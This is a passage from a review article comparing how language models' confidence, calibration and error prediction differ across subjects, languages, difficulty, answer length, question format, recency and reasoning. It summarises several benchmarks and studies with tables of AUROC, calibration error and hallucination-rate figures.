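A more direct remedy is to hold the question fixed. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, which pairs right and wrong answers to the same question. The subject and difficulty are identical within each pair, so neither can help the probe. Probes still reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 in 11 models, and checks indicated that answer length did not explain the result. Hidden states therefore carry information about correctness beyond the subject of the question. But probes trained on one set of questions scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The researchers also supplied the answers, and hidden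 states may be less informative when a model writes its own.

Even with the question held fixed, a probe trained on correct answers may have learned the model's own judgement instead of correctness, because a model usually judges its right answers to be right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which judgement and correctness conflict, using four models with up to 14 billion parameters. The probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. A direction associated with the model's judgement carried over between mathematics and factual recall in every model, while the direction associated with correctness did not. A probe that follows the model's judgement can still catch errors that the model would reject, but it will tend to miss the ones that the model endorses.

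## How much do confidence and calibration differ between topics?

A model may be less certain in law than in biology, it may be worse calibrated in law, or its uncertainty may predict its errors less well. Each of these differences can occur without the others, and most studies measure only one. A calibration score pooled across topics can hide differences between them because overconfidence in one topic can cancel out underconfidence in another.

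### How questions get their topics

Most comparisons use a benchmark's own categories as topics. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, sorts about 12,000 questions into 13 subjects and an "other" group. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) includes examples that show the borders between subjects are partly arbitrary. One psychology question describes a depressed 66-year-old with rhythmic hand movements and asks for the likely disease, so it could equally count as health. One law question asks for the best criticism of a theory of judicial reasoning, and would fit in philosophy.

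If a set of questions has no topic labels, researchers can turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and use an algorithm to group the questions into clusters. This requires no labelling by hand, but the clusters may follow wording or format instead of subject, and the results can change with the number of clusters. Researchers can also have another language model label the questions, but its mistakes then become part of the data.

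### Entropy in 14 subjects

Sychev and colleagues had four open models answer the MMLU-Pro questions with only an option number. They computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at the answer, then measured how well it separated wrong answers from right ones in each subject. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Subject | Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
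|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 717 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Economics | 844 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Computer science | 410 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Other | 924 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Psychology | 798 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Health | 818 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Philosophy | 499 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Physics | 1,299 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
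| Business | 789 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Engineering | 969 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 1,351 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Chemistry | 1,132 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Law | 1,101 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| History | 381 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| All questions | 12,032 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

For Qwen 72B, entropy is a good predictor of error in biology but a mediocre one in history. This gap of 0.16 is unlikely to be due to chance. If half of the history answers were wrong, the margin of error for history would be about ±0.05, and the margin for biology is smaller. The gap of 0.02 between history and law could easily be noise.

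Phi-4's entropy in law is unrelated to whether its answers are right. Mistral's scores of 0.44 in physics, chemistry and engineering are below chance, so its right answers tended to have slightly higher entropy than its wrong ones. With about 1,000 questions or more in each of these subjects, this is probably a real effect, though a small one. The paper describes Mistral as the base version in one place and the instruction-tuned version in another, so it is hard to say whether post-training contributed.

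These scores measure how well uncertainty predicts error, not how certain or well calibrated the models are. Average entropy would also be hard to compare, because about 2,000 of the questions have fewer than ten options. A model that gives every option equal probability has an entropy of 2.30 nats over ten options but 1.39 over four.

Sychev and colleagues drew calibration curves for each model as a whole, not for each subject. All four models were overconfident when their entropy was low. The smallest, Qwen 1.5B, was the best calibrated, although its AUROC was lower than that of Qwen 72B in 13 of the 14 subjects and equal in the other. The curves use entropy, rescaled from 0 to 1, as a confidence score. This score need not match the probability of being right, even in a model whose uncertainty is a good guide to whether its answers are right.

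### Does reasoning explain the differences?

Sychev and colleagues think that how well entropy works depends mainly on how much reasoning a question requires. In their view, entropy mainly reflects missing knowledge, so it works in biology and fails in mathematics. This is plausible for models that have to answer immediately. A model that can't work through a calculation first is partly guessing even when it picks the right option, so its right and wrong answers would have similar entropy.

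As a test of this idea, a larger model, Mistral Large, labelled each question by whether it needed complex reasoning and whether it took few, some or many steps. The share of questions that needed complex reasoning ranged from about 50 per cent in philosophy to about 90 per cent in engineering. The table shows the AUROC of entropy for each label across all subjects.

| Label | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
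|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complex reasoning | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Few steps | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Some steps | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Many steps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Entropy predicts errors less well on questions that need more reasoning, but the effect is too small to explain the differences between subjects. For Qwen 72B, AUROC changes by 0.03 with one label and by 0.06 with the other, compared with a difference of 0.16 between biology and history. If the need for complex reasoning lowered AUROC by 0.03 and nothing else mattered, engineering, where 90 per cent of questions need it, would score only about 0.01 below philosophy, where 50 per cent do. Qwen 72B does show that gap, but by the same calculation all 14 subjects should lie within 0.03 of one another.

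Law fits the explanation worst. Legal and historical questions seem to depend heavily on knowledge, but Qwen 72B's entropy is least informative in these two subjects. Phi-4 scores lower in law than in mathematics, the paper's main example of a subject that requires reasoning.

Sychev and colleagues suspect that Mistral Large's estimates of the number of steps are imprecise. Wrong estimates put questions in the wrong groups and shrink the measured difference, so the true effect of reasoning could be larger, but confirming this would require better estimates. Mistral Large also rated each question's difficulty, from high school to postgraduate level, and these ratings predicted the models' errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). Question length and difficulty also vary between subjects and could account for part of the spread.

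The models in this study answered without reasoning first, and the strongest models of late 2026 show a different pattern. In October, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them on HLE-Diamond, a set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions at the limit of expert ability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each got 78 per cent of the reasoning questions right, but only 58 and 50 per cent of the knowledge questions. These scores measure accuracy rather than confidence or calibration, and the two halves may not be equally hard for people. Still, these models now seem to make more errors from missing knowledge than from faulty reasoning.

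### Knowing when not to answer

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the same company, tests whether models recognise what they do not know in different fields. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or the name of a court case.

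The models have no access to tools. The prompt names the topic and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two scores summarise the result:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

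The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. Combining the two definitions gives:

index = 100 × [accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)]

At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, at 39 per cent. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent and an index of about −10, while Grok 4 had a rate of 64 per cent and an index close to zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, although its accuracy was only 36 per cent, because it gave a wrong answer to just under half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

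Scores have risen a great deal since then. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with a score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The company then revised the benchmark, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting faulty ones. Claude Opus 5.5 led the revised version in October with 48. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranking with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent.

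These two figures imply that about 12 per cent of Fable 5.2's replies were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 per cent of replies that were not correct, was therefore roughly 57 per cent. Fable 5.2 leads because it answers more questions correctly, but other models are much better at declining to answer when they would be wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, and the tiny LFM3-1.7B came third with 8 per cent, so a model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly.

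A model can have a high hallucination rate and still be well calibrated. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5 in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. Fable 5.2 was right on about 87 per cent of the questions it attempted, excluding partly correct answers. A perfectly calibrated model could produce these results by answering every question on which its confidence exceeded 0.5. Checking whether Fable 5.2 is calibrated would also require its confidence in each answer.

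Different models led in different domains at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 ranked first in business, and Grok 4 in both health and the sciences. Weaker models also varied by domain. Grok 4 Fast, for example, ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the rankings no longer help in choosing a model, but they still show why it is useful to check a model in the domain where it will be used.

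Artificial Analysis publishes current domain results in a chart that colours each score relative to other models' scores in that domain. A model that is green in law and red in health does better than other models in law and worse in health, but it may still get more health questions right than legal ones. Filtering out easy questions also makes it difficult to compare domains, since it affects how hard each domain's questions are.

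Differences between single topics are especially uncertain because each topic has few questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists 3,000 questions for the revised version, which each model answers once. If the questions are spread evenly over the domains, there are 500 in each. For a model that gets 60 per cent right and 20 per cent wrong, the margin of error is then about 7 index points either way for a domain and almost 20 for one of 42 equally large topics. This error comes from the choice of questions, so it would remain even if a model's answers were stable. Jackson and colleagues found that scores hardly changed over ten repeated runs, which shows only that the answers vary little. They also published a tenth of the original questions, about 14 per topic, and warn that this set is too small for conclusions about a domain or topic.

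### Facts tied to one language

Many of the sources behind AA-Omniscience come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, so its results provide little evidence of how models handle, for example, Hungarian law or Thai politics. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined such local knowledge in nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hungarian and Thai. It defined topics by the links between Wikipedia's language editions. A subject counted as specific to a language if its article had no counterpart in any other language. The general questions came from the articles with the most counterparts.

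A typical general question is which continent the Nile flows through, and a typical specific one is who founded Hungary's Teleki Blanka award. Native speakers checked the questions, leaving 1,306 general and 841 specific ones. Twelve models answered them and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the models' average expected calibration error (ECE) on the questions in their original language and in English translation.

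| | General facts | Language-specific facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| English translation | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The language of the question cannot be the main reason for the higher ECE on specific facts, because the gap is just as wide when every question is in English.

The models evidently knew far fewer of the specific facts. Jiang and colleagues measured success with an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The average F-score across the 12 models fell from about 75 on general facts to about 22 on specific ones, a larger change than the 37-point rise in ECE. The comparison is rough, since an F-score is not an accuracy, but it suggests that the models lowered their confidence on unfamiliar facts by much less than they needed to.

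It is less clear that culture plays a part. An article that exists in only one language is usually about something obscure, so these questions differ from the general ones in rarity as well as subject. Questions about minor villages in England might produce a similar result. Separating the effects of culture and rarity would require local and global facts that appear equally often in the training text.

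The five reasoning models were all among the six best calibrated. Their traces suggest that errors have different causes in the two sets. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o split the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into separate thoughts and judge each one. When the models failed on a general fact, they had often reached the right answer and then dropped it. This was much rarer for language-specific facts, as one would expect if the models lacked the knowledge. The traces were about equally long in both sets, so their length would not have warned a user that the models could not answer the questions about language-specific facts.

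The models' strengths also depended on the language. DeepSeek-R1 had an F-score of 52 on facts specific to Chinese, compared with 24 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o led DeepSeek-R1 by 38 to 25 on facts specific to Korean. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones will answer more of the questions correctly.

### What "probably" means from task to task

Models often express confidence with phrases such as "I think" or "probably", and comparing these phrases between topics assumes that each one means the same in every topic. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this assumption in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models and 11 question sets. For every sentence that contained a hedge, they sampled further answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this share over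 all sentences with the same hedge to get the confidence level that the hedge stands for. A model might use "perhaps" for much higher confidence than a person would, but the phrase would still be informative if the model always used it that way.

Within one question set, the confidence levels behind words such as "probably" were fairly stable. Liu and Cohan estimated these levels on one part of a set and used them to predict each model's confidence in new sentences from the same set, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16. When they used the levels from one set to predict confidence in another, the error rose for all 13 models, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. If a user learns from trivia questions that GPT-5's "probably" stands for 0.8, the model's confidence when it uses the same word in another task could easily be 0.55.

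Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but this is weak evidence of consistency. Its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, so the levels had little room to shift, and a reader would learn little from which hedge it chose.

For most models, hedges ranked in a similar order of confidence from set to set, largely because sentences with no hedge tended to rank as the most confident. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most models, the confidence behind a given hedge was also higher on the sets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" may deserve more trust in an easy subject than in a hard one.

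Liu and Cohan's question sets differ in format and difficulty as well as content, so subject alone may not shift the meaning of a hedge this much. The researchers compare hedges with the model's self-consistency, not its accuracy. Different readers also take the same phrase to mean different probabilities, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence a sentence conveys as a distribution over readers' interpretations instead of a single number.

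### Questions without an agreed answer

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers were right, so a model's forecasts cannot be checked until the outcomes are known. If an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening, even the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24, whereas a perfectly informed model would score 0 on questions about the past. A high average Brier score on elections or share prices therefore does not prove that a model is bad at judging its own knowledge of politics or finance.

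No record will ever show which answer to a moral dilemma was correct. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC are therefore undefined unless somebody supplies an answer key, and the result then depends on whose judgement the key contains. Researchers can still measure the spread of the model's answers. A small spread shows that the model gives the same answer consistently, which may reflect its post-training more than the strength of the arguments.

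One could compare the spread of a model's answers with the division of opinion among people. Suppose 60 per cent of people would approve of an action and 40 per cent would not, while a model approves in 95 per cent of its samples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is 0.56 nats. For facts, Tomov and colleagues treat this divergence as a gap in knowledge. Here it only measures how far the model's answers differ from public opinion, and that difference may be justified.

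Many subjects mix settled and contested questions. The MMLU-Pro law question about the best criticism of a legal theory has an official answer, but lawyers could reasonably defend more than one of the options. If law has many such questions, a model that spreads its probability over the defensible options will look uncertain whether or not its choice matches the answer key, and entropy will poorly predict which answers are marked wrong. This might partly explain the low AUROC in law, but testing it would require several legal experts to answer the questions independently.

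### Patterns across models

On MMLU-Pro, which subjects are easiest to monitor depends partly on the model. Across the 14 subjects, AUROC values correlate at 0.77 between the two Qwen models and at 0.65 between Phi-4 and Qwen 72B. Mistral's values correlate at 0.44 with Qwen 72B's and at only 0.21 with Phi-4's. Biology has the highest AUROC for every model, tied with psychology for Mistral. Law ranks last for Phi-4 and Qwen 1.5B and second to last for Qwen 72B, but fifth for Mistral.

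How well entropy predicts error depends more on the model than on the subject. AUROC over all questions ranges from 0.52 for Mistral to 0.77 for Qwen 72B, a larger gap than the one between Qwen 72B's best and worst subjects. Even in history, its worst subject, Qwen 72B's entropy predicts error better than Phi-4's does in any subject except biology. Size alone does not explain the differences between models, because Qwen 1.5B does better than the much larger Mistral model in all 14 subjects.

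Among these results, calibration differs most on obscure local facts, where models are overconfident. This fits the evidence that models know less about rare things. The order of the subjects in the middle and the best model for a given domain or language change from one comparison to the next. A result such as "models are unreliable in law" therefore needs to include the model and the measure used, and it may not hold for newer models.

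## What else changes when the topic changes?

A set of law questions usually differs from a set of biology questions in more than subject matter. The law questions may be harder, need longer answers, offer fewer answer choices or depend on more recent facts. Each of these properties can change a model's uncertainty, or the measured value of it, even when the subject stays the same.

### Difficulty

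The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by 9 points overall, but this average covers six very different sets of questions. On HaluEval, the models rated supplied answers, about half of which were deliberately false, instead of answering questions themselves. The table shows the results for each set, averaged over the models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
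|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers | 52% | 69% |

If the six sets count equally, average confidence is 80 per cent and average accuracy is 73 per cent, so the size of the overall gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on LSAT-AR, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

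These sets also differ in subject and format, so we cannot isolate the effect of difficulty from the table. LSAT-AR allows a partial check, because the same 86 puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models got at least 95 per cent right, with an average confidence of 94 per cent. The other seven averaged 37 per cent right, with an average confidence of 78 per cent. The subject alone can't explain why only the second group was so overconfident, though the two groups may differ in other ways too.

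Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while the subject stays the same. Each question gives the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached. The model estimates the person's age at death and states the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier. The true probability comes from official US life tables. For an estimate *k* and a margin of *r* years, it is:

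P(within *r* years) = Σ (chance of surviving to age *i*) × (chance of dying at age *i*), for *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the true probability was 9.6 per cent. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5 per cent and the true probability was 92.0 per cent. The estimates were nearly as good as possible, with an average success probability of 53 per cent compared with a maximum of 57 per cent, so the problem was mainly the models' confidence.

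This pattern, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, is called the hard-easy effect. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s. Michael and colleagues measured its strength by regressing overconfidence on difficulty. A slope near 0 means confidence follows difficulty closely, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly changes with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996.

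Some models may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found clear signs of this in about 71 per cent of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the lowest slopes. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still had a slope of only 0.18, so memorisation probably doesn't fully explain why reasoning models did better.

LifeEval may even understate the effect in ordinary subjects, because its prompt states the margin and so makes the difficulty obvious. A legal question contains no sign that the model never learned the relevant rule. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on ordinary question sets of varying difficulty, three models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

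### How noise produces a hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less with difficulty than accuracy does, so no special bias is needed to explain the effect.

Suppose a model has only a noisy indication of how likely it is to answer each question correctly. The best use of such an indication is to move part of the way from the average accuracy *m* towards it. For questions with a true accuracy of *a*, the average confidence is then:

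confidence = *m* + *b*(*a* − *m*)

Here *b* is the share of the variation in the indication that reflects real differences between questions, and the rest is noise. Subtracting the accuracy gives:

overconfidence = (1 − *b*)(*m* − *a*)

The model is therefore overconfident wherever its accuracy is below average and underconfident wherever it is above. With *m* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.5, its average confidence is 0.675 on a law test where its accuracy is 0.60, which is 7.5 points too high. On a biology test where its accuracy is 0.90, its average confidence is 0.825, which is 7.5 points too low. The model uses the same rule in both subjects and can be perfectly calibrated over all questions together, so it looks overconfident in law only because law is harder.

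This kind of noise cannot explain why the models were overconfident on average, because the errors in the formula cancel out when the average accuracy is *m*. The overconfidence must have another cause, such as test questions that are harder than those the model's confidence is calibrated for, or post-training that rewards confident answers.

### Answer length

Some questions can be answered in a single word, while others take several sentences. Longer answers tend to have lower sequence probabilities, and length can also affect how an answer is marked. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that these two effects together can make an uncertainty score look better or worse than it is.

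Many researchers mark answers automatically by measuring word overlap with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L (F1), gives a lower score when the answer contains words that the reference doesn't. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was founded in 1913" scores about 0.17, so a typical threshold of 0.5 marks it wrong. Its sequence probability is probably low too. An uncertainty score based on that probability then seems to detect an error, but both results are due only to the answer's length.

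Santilli and colleagues prove that marking errors unrelated to the uncertainty score add noise and tend to pull AUROC towards 0.5, but favour no particular method. They also prove that errors raise or lower AUROC systematically when they depend on something that also affects the score. For example, a marker that rejects long answers raises AUROC for scores that increase with length and lowers it for scores that decrease with length.

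The researchers compared eight uncertainty methods on four models and four sets of questions, changing only how the answers were marked. The ranking of the methods changed with the marker. Under markers based on shared words or similar embeddings, answer length was competitive with real uncertainty methods. When language models did the marking, answer length came last. Language-model markers also agreed best with human judgements of 450 answers, but they can have biases, for example towards a style of writing that also affects stated confidence.

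None of these tests compared topics, but the same effects would distort a comparison between topics whose answers differ in length. A model might be right 80 per cent of the time in both biology and law, but answer biology questions in one word and legal questions in a sentence. If the marker rejects half of the right legal answers, measured accuracy in law falls to 40 per cent. The longer legal answers also have lower sequence probability, so the model appears both less knowledgeable and less certain in law. Pooling the two subjects would then make sequence probability look like a better predictor of error than it is, because legal answers have higher uncertainty scores and are more often marked wrong.

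### Question format

Some tests offer two answer options and others offer ten. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, measured the effect of the number of options on fixed facts, such as where the politician Balach Marri died. They turned each possible answer into a statement, computed the probability the model assigned to it, and rescaled the probabilities over the options to sum to 1. They used the highest rescaled probability as the confidence score. For facts with 60 possible answers, they drew smaller sets of options at random and repeated the test.

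More answer options lowered both confidence and accuracy, but at different rates. In generative models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster, so these overconfident models became much better calibrated. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell faster at first, and calibration got worse before it improved. Beyond 15 to 20 options, calibration error hardly changed in the larger models. Kissling and colleagues also found that models looked worse calibrated on FACTOR, a test with four options, than on the team's own set of facts. When the team reduced its own questions to five options, models with similar accuracy had similar calibration errors on both tests. For example, at an accuracy of about 49 per cent, the errors were 0.33 and 0.32. The apparent difference between the two bodies of knowledge therefore came mostly from the number of options.

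The type of self-assessment seems to matter for open questions, which have no list of options. *CritiCal* (2025) reports that models' stated uncertainty about a question was better calibrated on open questions, while their stated confidence in an answer was better calibrated on multiple-choice ones. The open and multiple-choice sets contained different questions, so format may not be the only reason. Open questions can also have several right answers, and *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that this lowers confidence even as accuracy rises.

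The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the format. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each model's answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The probability of the answer's tokens averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and its probability. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, mostly because the prompt told the model to give only a short guess. Without this instruction, a chat model often begins its reply with a full sentence, which may be why a bare "Canberra" has a low probability even when the model has learned the fact. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

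### Recent facts

Politics, finance and sport depend on recent facts much more than anatomy does. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of dates within a single subject, using 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. One version of each question asked only for the value. In another, each possible value appeared twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Chance accuracy was about 27 per cent.

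GPT-5 got 76 per cent of these facts right but chose "I know" for only 38 per cent of the full set. It was right about 61 per cent of the facts it had marked as guesses. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, was overconfident about recent facts. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept choosing "I know" at a high rate until early 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer says the training data ends in December 2023. Training data may cover the last months before a cutoff poorly because people had not yet written much about them when the developer collected the text.

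When the prompt told GPT-5 to answer as if the current date were before the event, the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, while accuracy hardly changed.

When a fact changes after training, a model can still be confident in the old answer. Llama 2, for instance, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty reveals such changes, using 3,511 questions about who governs, coaches, chairs or owns something. Existing methods based on uncertainty, correctness and consistency had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to chance. A probe trained to detect changed facts reached 0.80 to 0.93 in six open models, even when every question concerned a year after the model's cutoff. The hidden states evidently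 contain some information about which facts are likely to have changed, but the usual uncertainty scores don't capture it.

Some aspects of model behavior do change with how recent the topic is. On questions about news events, *TiEBe* (2025) found stable accuracy for events from 2015 to 2022, then a marked drop for events from 2023 to 2025. Most of the models also declined to answer more of the questions about those later events. All this evidence is correlational, because the amount of training text about an event varies with its date.

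### Amount of reasoning

The more steps a question takes, the more chances a model has to go wrong. If an answer depends on ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of being right. A model that stays 95 per cent confident throughout will be overconfident by about 35 points. In tests of four open models, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that the models' stated confidence in their reasoning so far stayed close to their confidence in the latest step and did not fall as steps accumulated.

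*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports something similar for token probabilities. Their calibration error grew with each step, while average confidence hardly changed. But the paper judged every step by whether the final answer was right, so it did not measure whether the steps were correct.

Comparisons between questions are harder to interpret because questions that need more reasoning also tend to be more difficult. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) separated answer length from question difficulty by sampling ten answers to each mathematics question from two small reasoning models. Across questions on the MATH test, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. Among answers to the same question, the relationship between length and accuracy was weaker. In most cases accuracy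 rose slightly with length and then fell, and it was usually highest among the shorter answers. Much of the difference in length between right and wrong answers therefore seems to reflect the questions, although the limit of 8,000 tokens per answer may also have made some long answers wrong.

Reasoning can change a model's confidence even when the question stays the same. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every setting of reasoning effort. Moving from low to high effort increased the expected calibration error (ECE) by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, and the increase means that the models became more confident in wrong answers. The comparison leaves out every question that extra reasoning helped a model solve, so it does not show that reasoning harms calibration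 overall.

### Controlling for length and difficulty

These properties tend to occur together, since hard questions often have long prompts and need long answers. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, used regression to separate some of them. Twelve models carried out 38 tasks in eight domains and rated each answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort required and their own ability. The researchers then fitted this equation for each model and each scale:

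log odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × prompt length + β₂ × response length + β₃ × self-rating

A β₃ of zero would mean that the rating adds no information about correctness beyond the two lengths. A second version of the regression replaced the lengths with two difficulty ratings from Claude Opus 4.7, one for a typical language model and one for a typical college graduate. Claude Opus 4.7 was not among the models tested. The table gives averages over the 12 models for the easier tasks. The gain in fit is the increase in McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how much better a regression fits than one with no predictors.

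| Self-rating | β₃, controlling for length | Gain in fit | β₃, controlling for difficulty | Gain in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | −0.74 | 0.088 | −0.27 | 0.008 |
| Ability | +0.57 | 0.061 | +0.23 | 0.008 |
| Confidence | +0.58 | 0.058 | +0.25 | 0.010 |

Raising confidence by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.8 when length is held constant, but by only about 1.3 when difficulty is held constant. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the ratings mostly retain their predictive value, and the coefficients do remain significant in most models, but confidence improves the fit only about a sixth as much once difficulty is included. So most of what a model's confidence reveals about its answers is something another model can estimate from the question alone. One model's estimate of difficulty is also imperfect, and a better measure might reduce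 the gain further.

Difficulty does not explain everything, however. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared types of task with average accuracy held constant, using the most predictive self-rating for each model and task. AUROC was 0.13 higher on tasks that only require retrieving a fact than on tasks that require common sense, while the types of reasoning did not differ significantly from one another. The retrieval group contained only three tasks, two of them about the periodic table. The effect of the reasoning labels on MMLU-Pro was in the same direction but much smaller.

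### Direction and strength of the evidence

In the table, "experimental" means that researchers changed the property while the subject, and usually the question itself, stayed the same.

| Property | Effect on uncertainty or its measurement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Greater difficulty | Confidence falls less than accuracy, so overconfidence rises | Experimental in LifeEval, correlational across question sets |
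| Longer answers | Sequence probability falls, and word-matching markers reject more right answers. AUROC can rise or fall | Experimental for the choice of marker, correlational for length |
| More answer options | Confidence and accuracy both fall. Calibration usually improves, most clearly in small models | Experimental |
| Prompt that asks for a short guess | Token probabilities rise and rank answers better | Experimental |
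| More recent facts | Accuracy falls near the training cutoff, and stated knowledge does not reliably follow | Correlational |
| Facts that changed after training | Answers become outdated, and the usual uncertainty scores barely detect it | Correlational |
| More reasoning steps | Confidence stays nearly constant while the chance of an error grows | Correlational |
| More reasoning effort on the same question | Confidence in persistently wrong answers rises | Experimental |
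| Retrieval instead of reasoning | Self-ratings separate right from wrong answers better | Correlational, controlling for accuracy |

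## Can confidence be corrected topic by topic?

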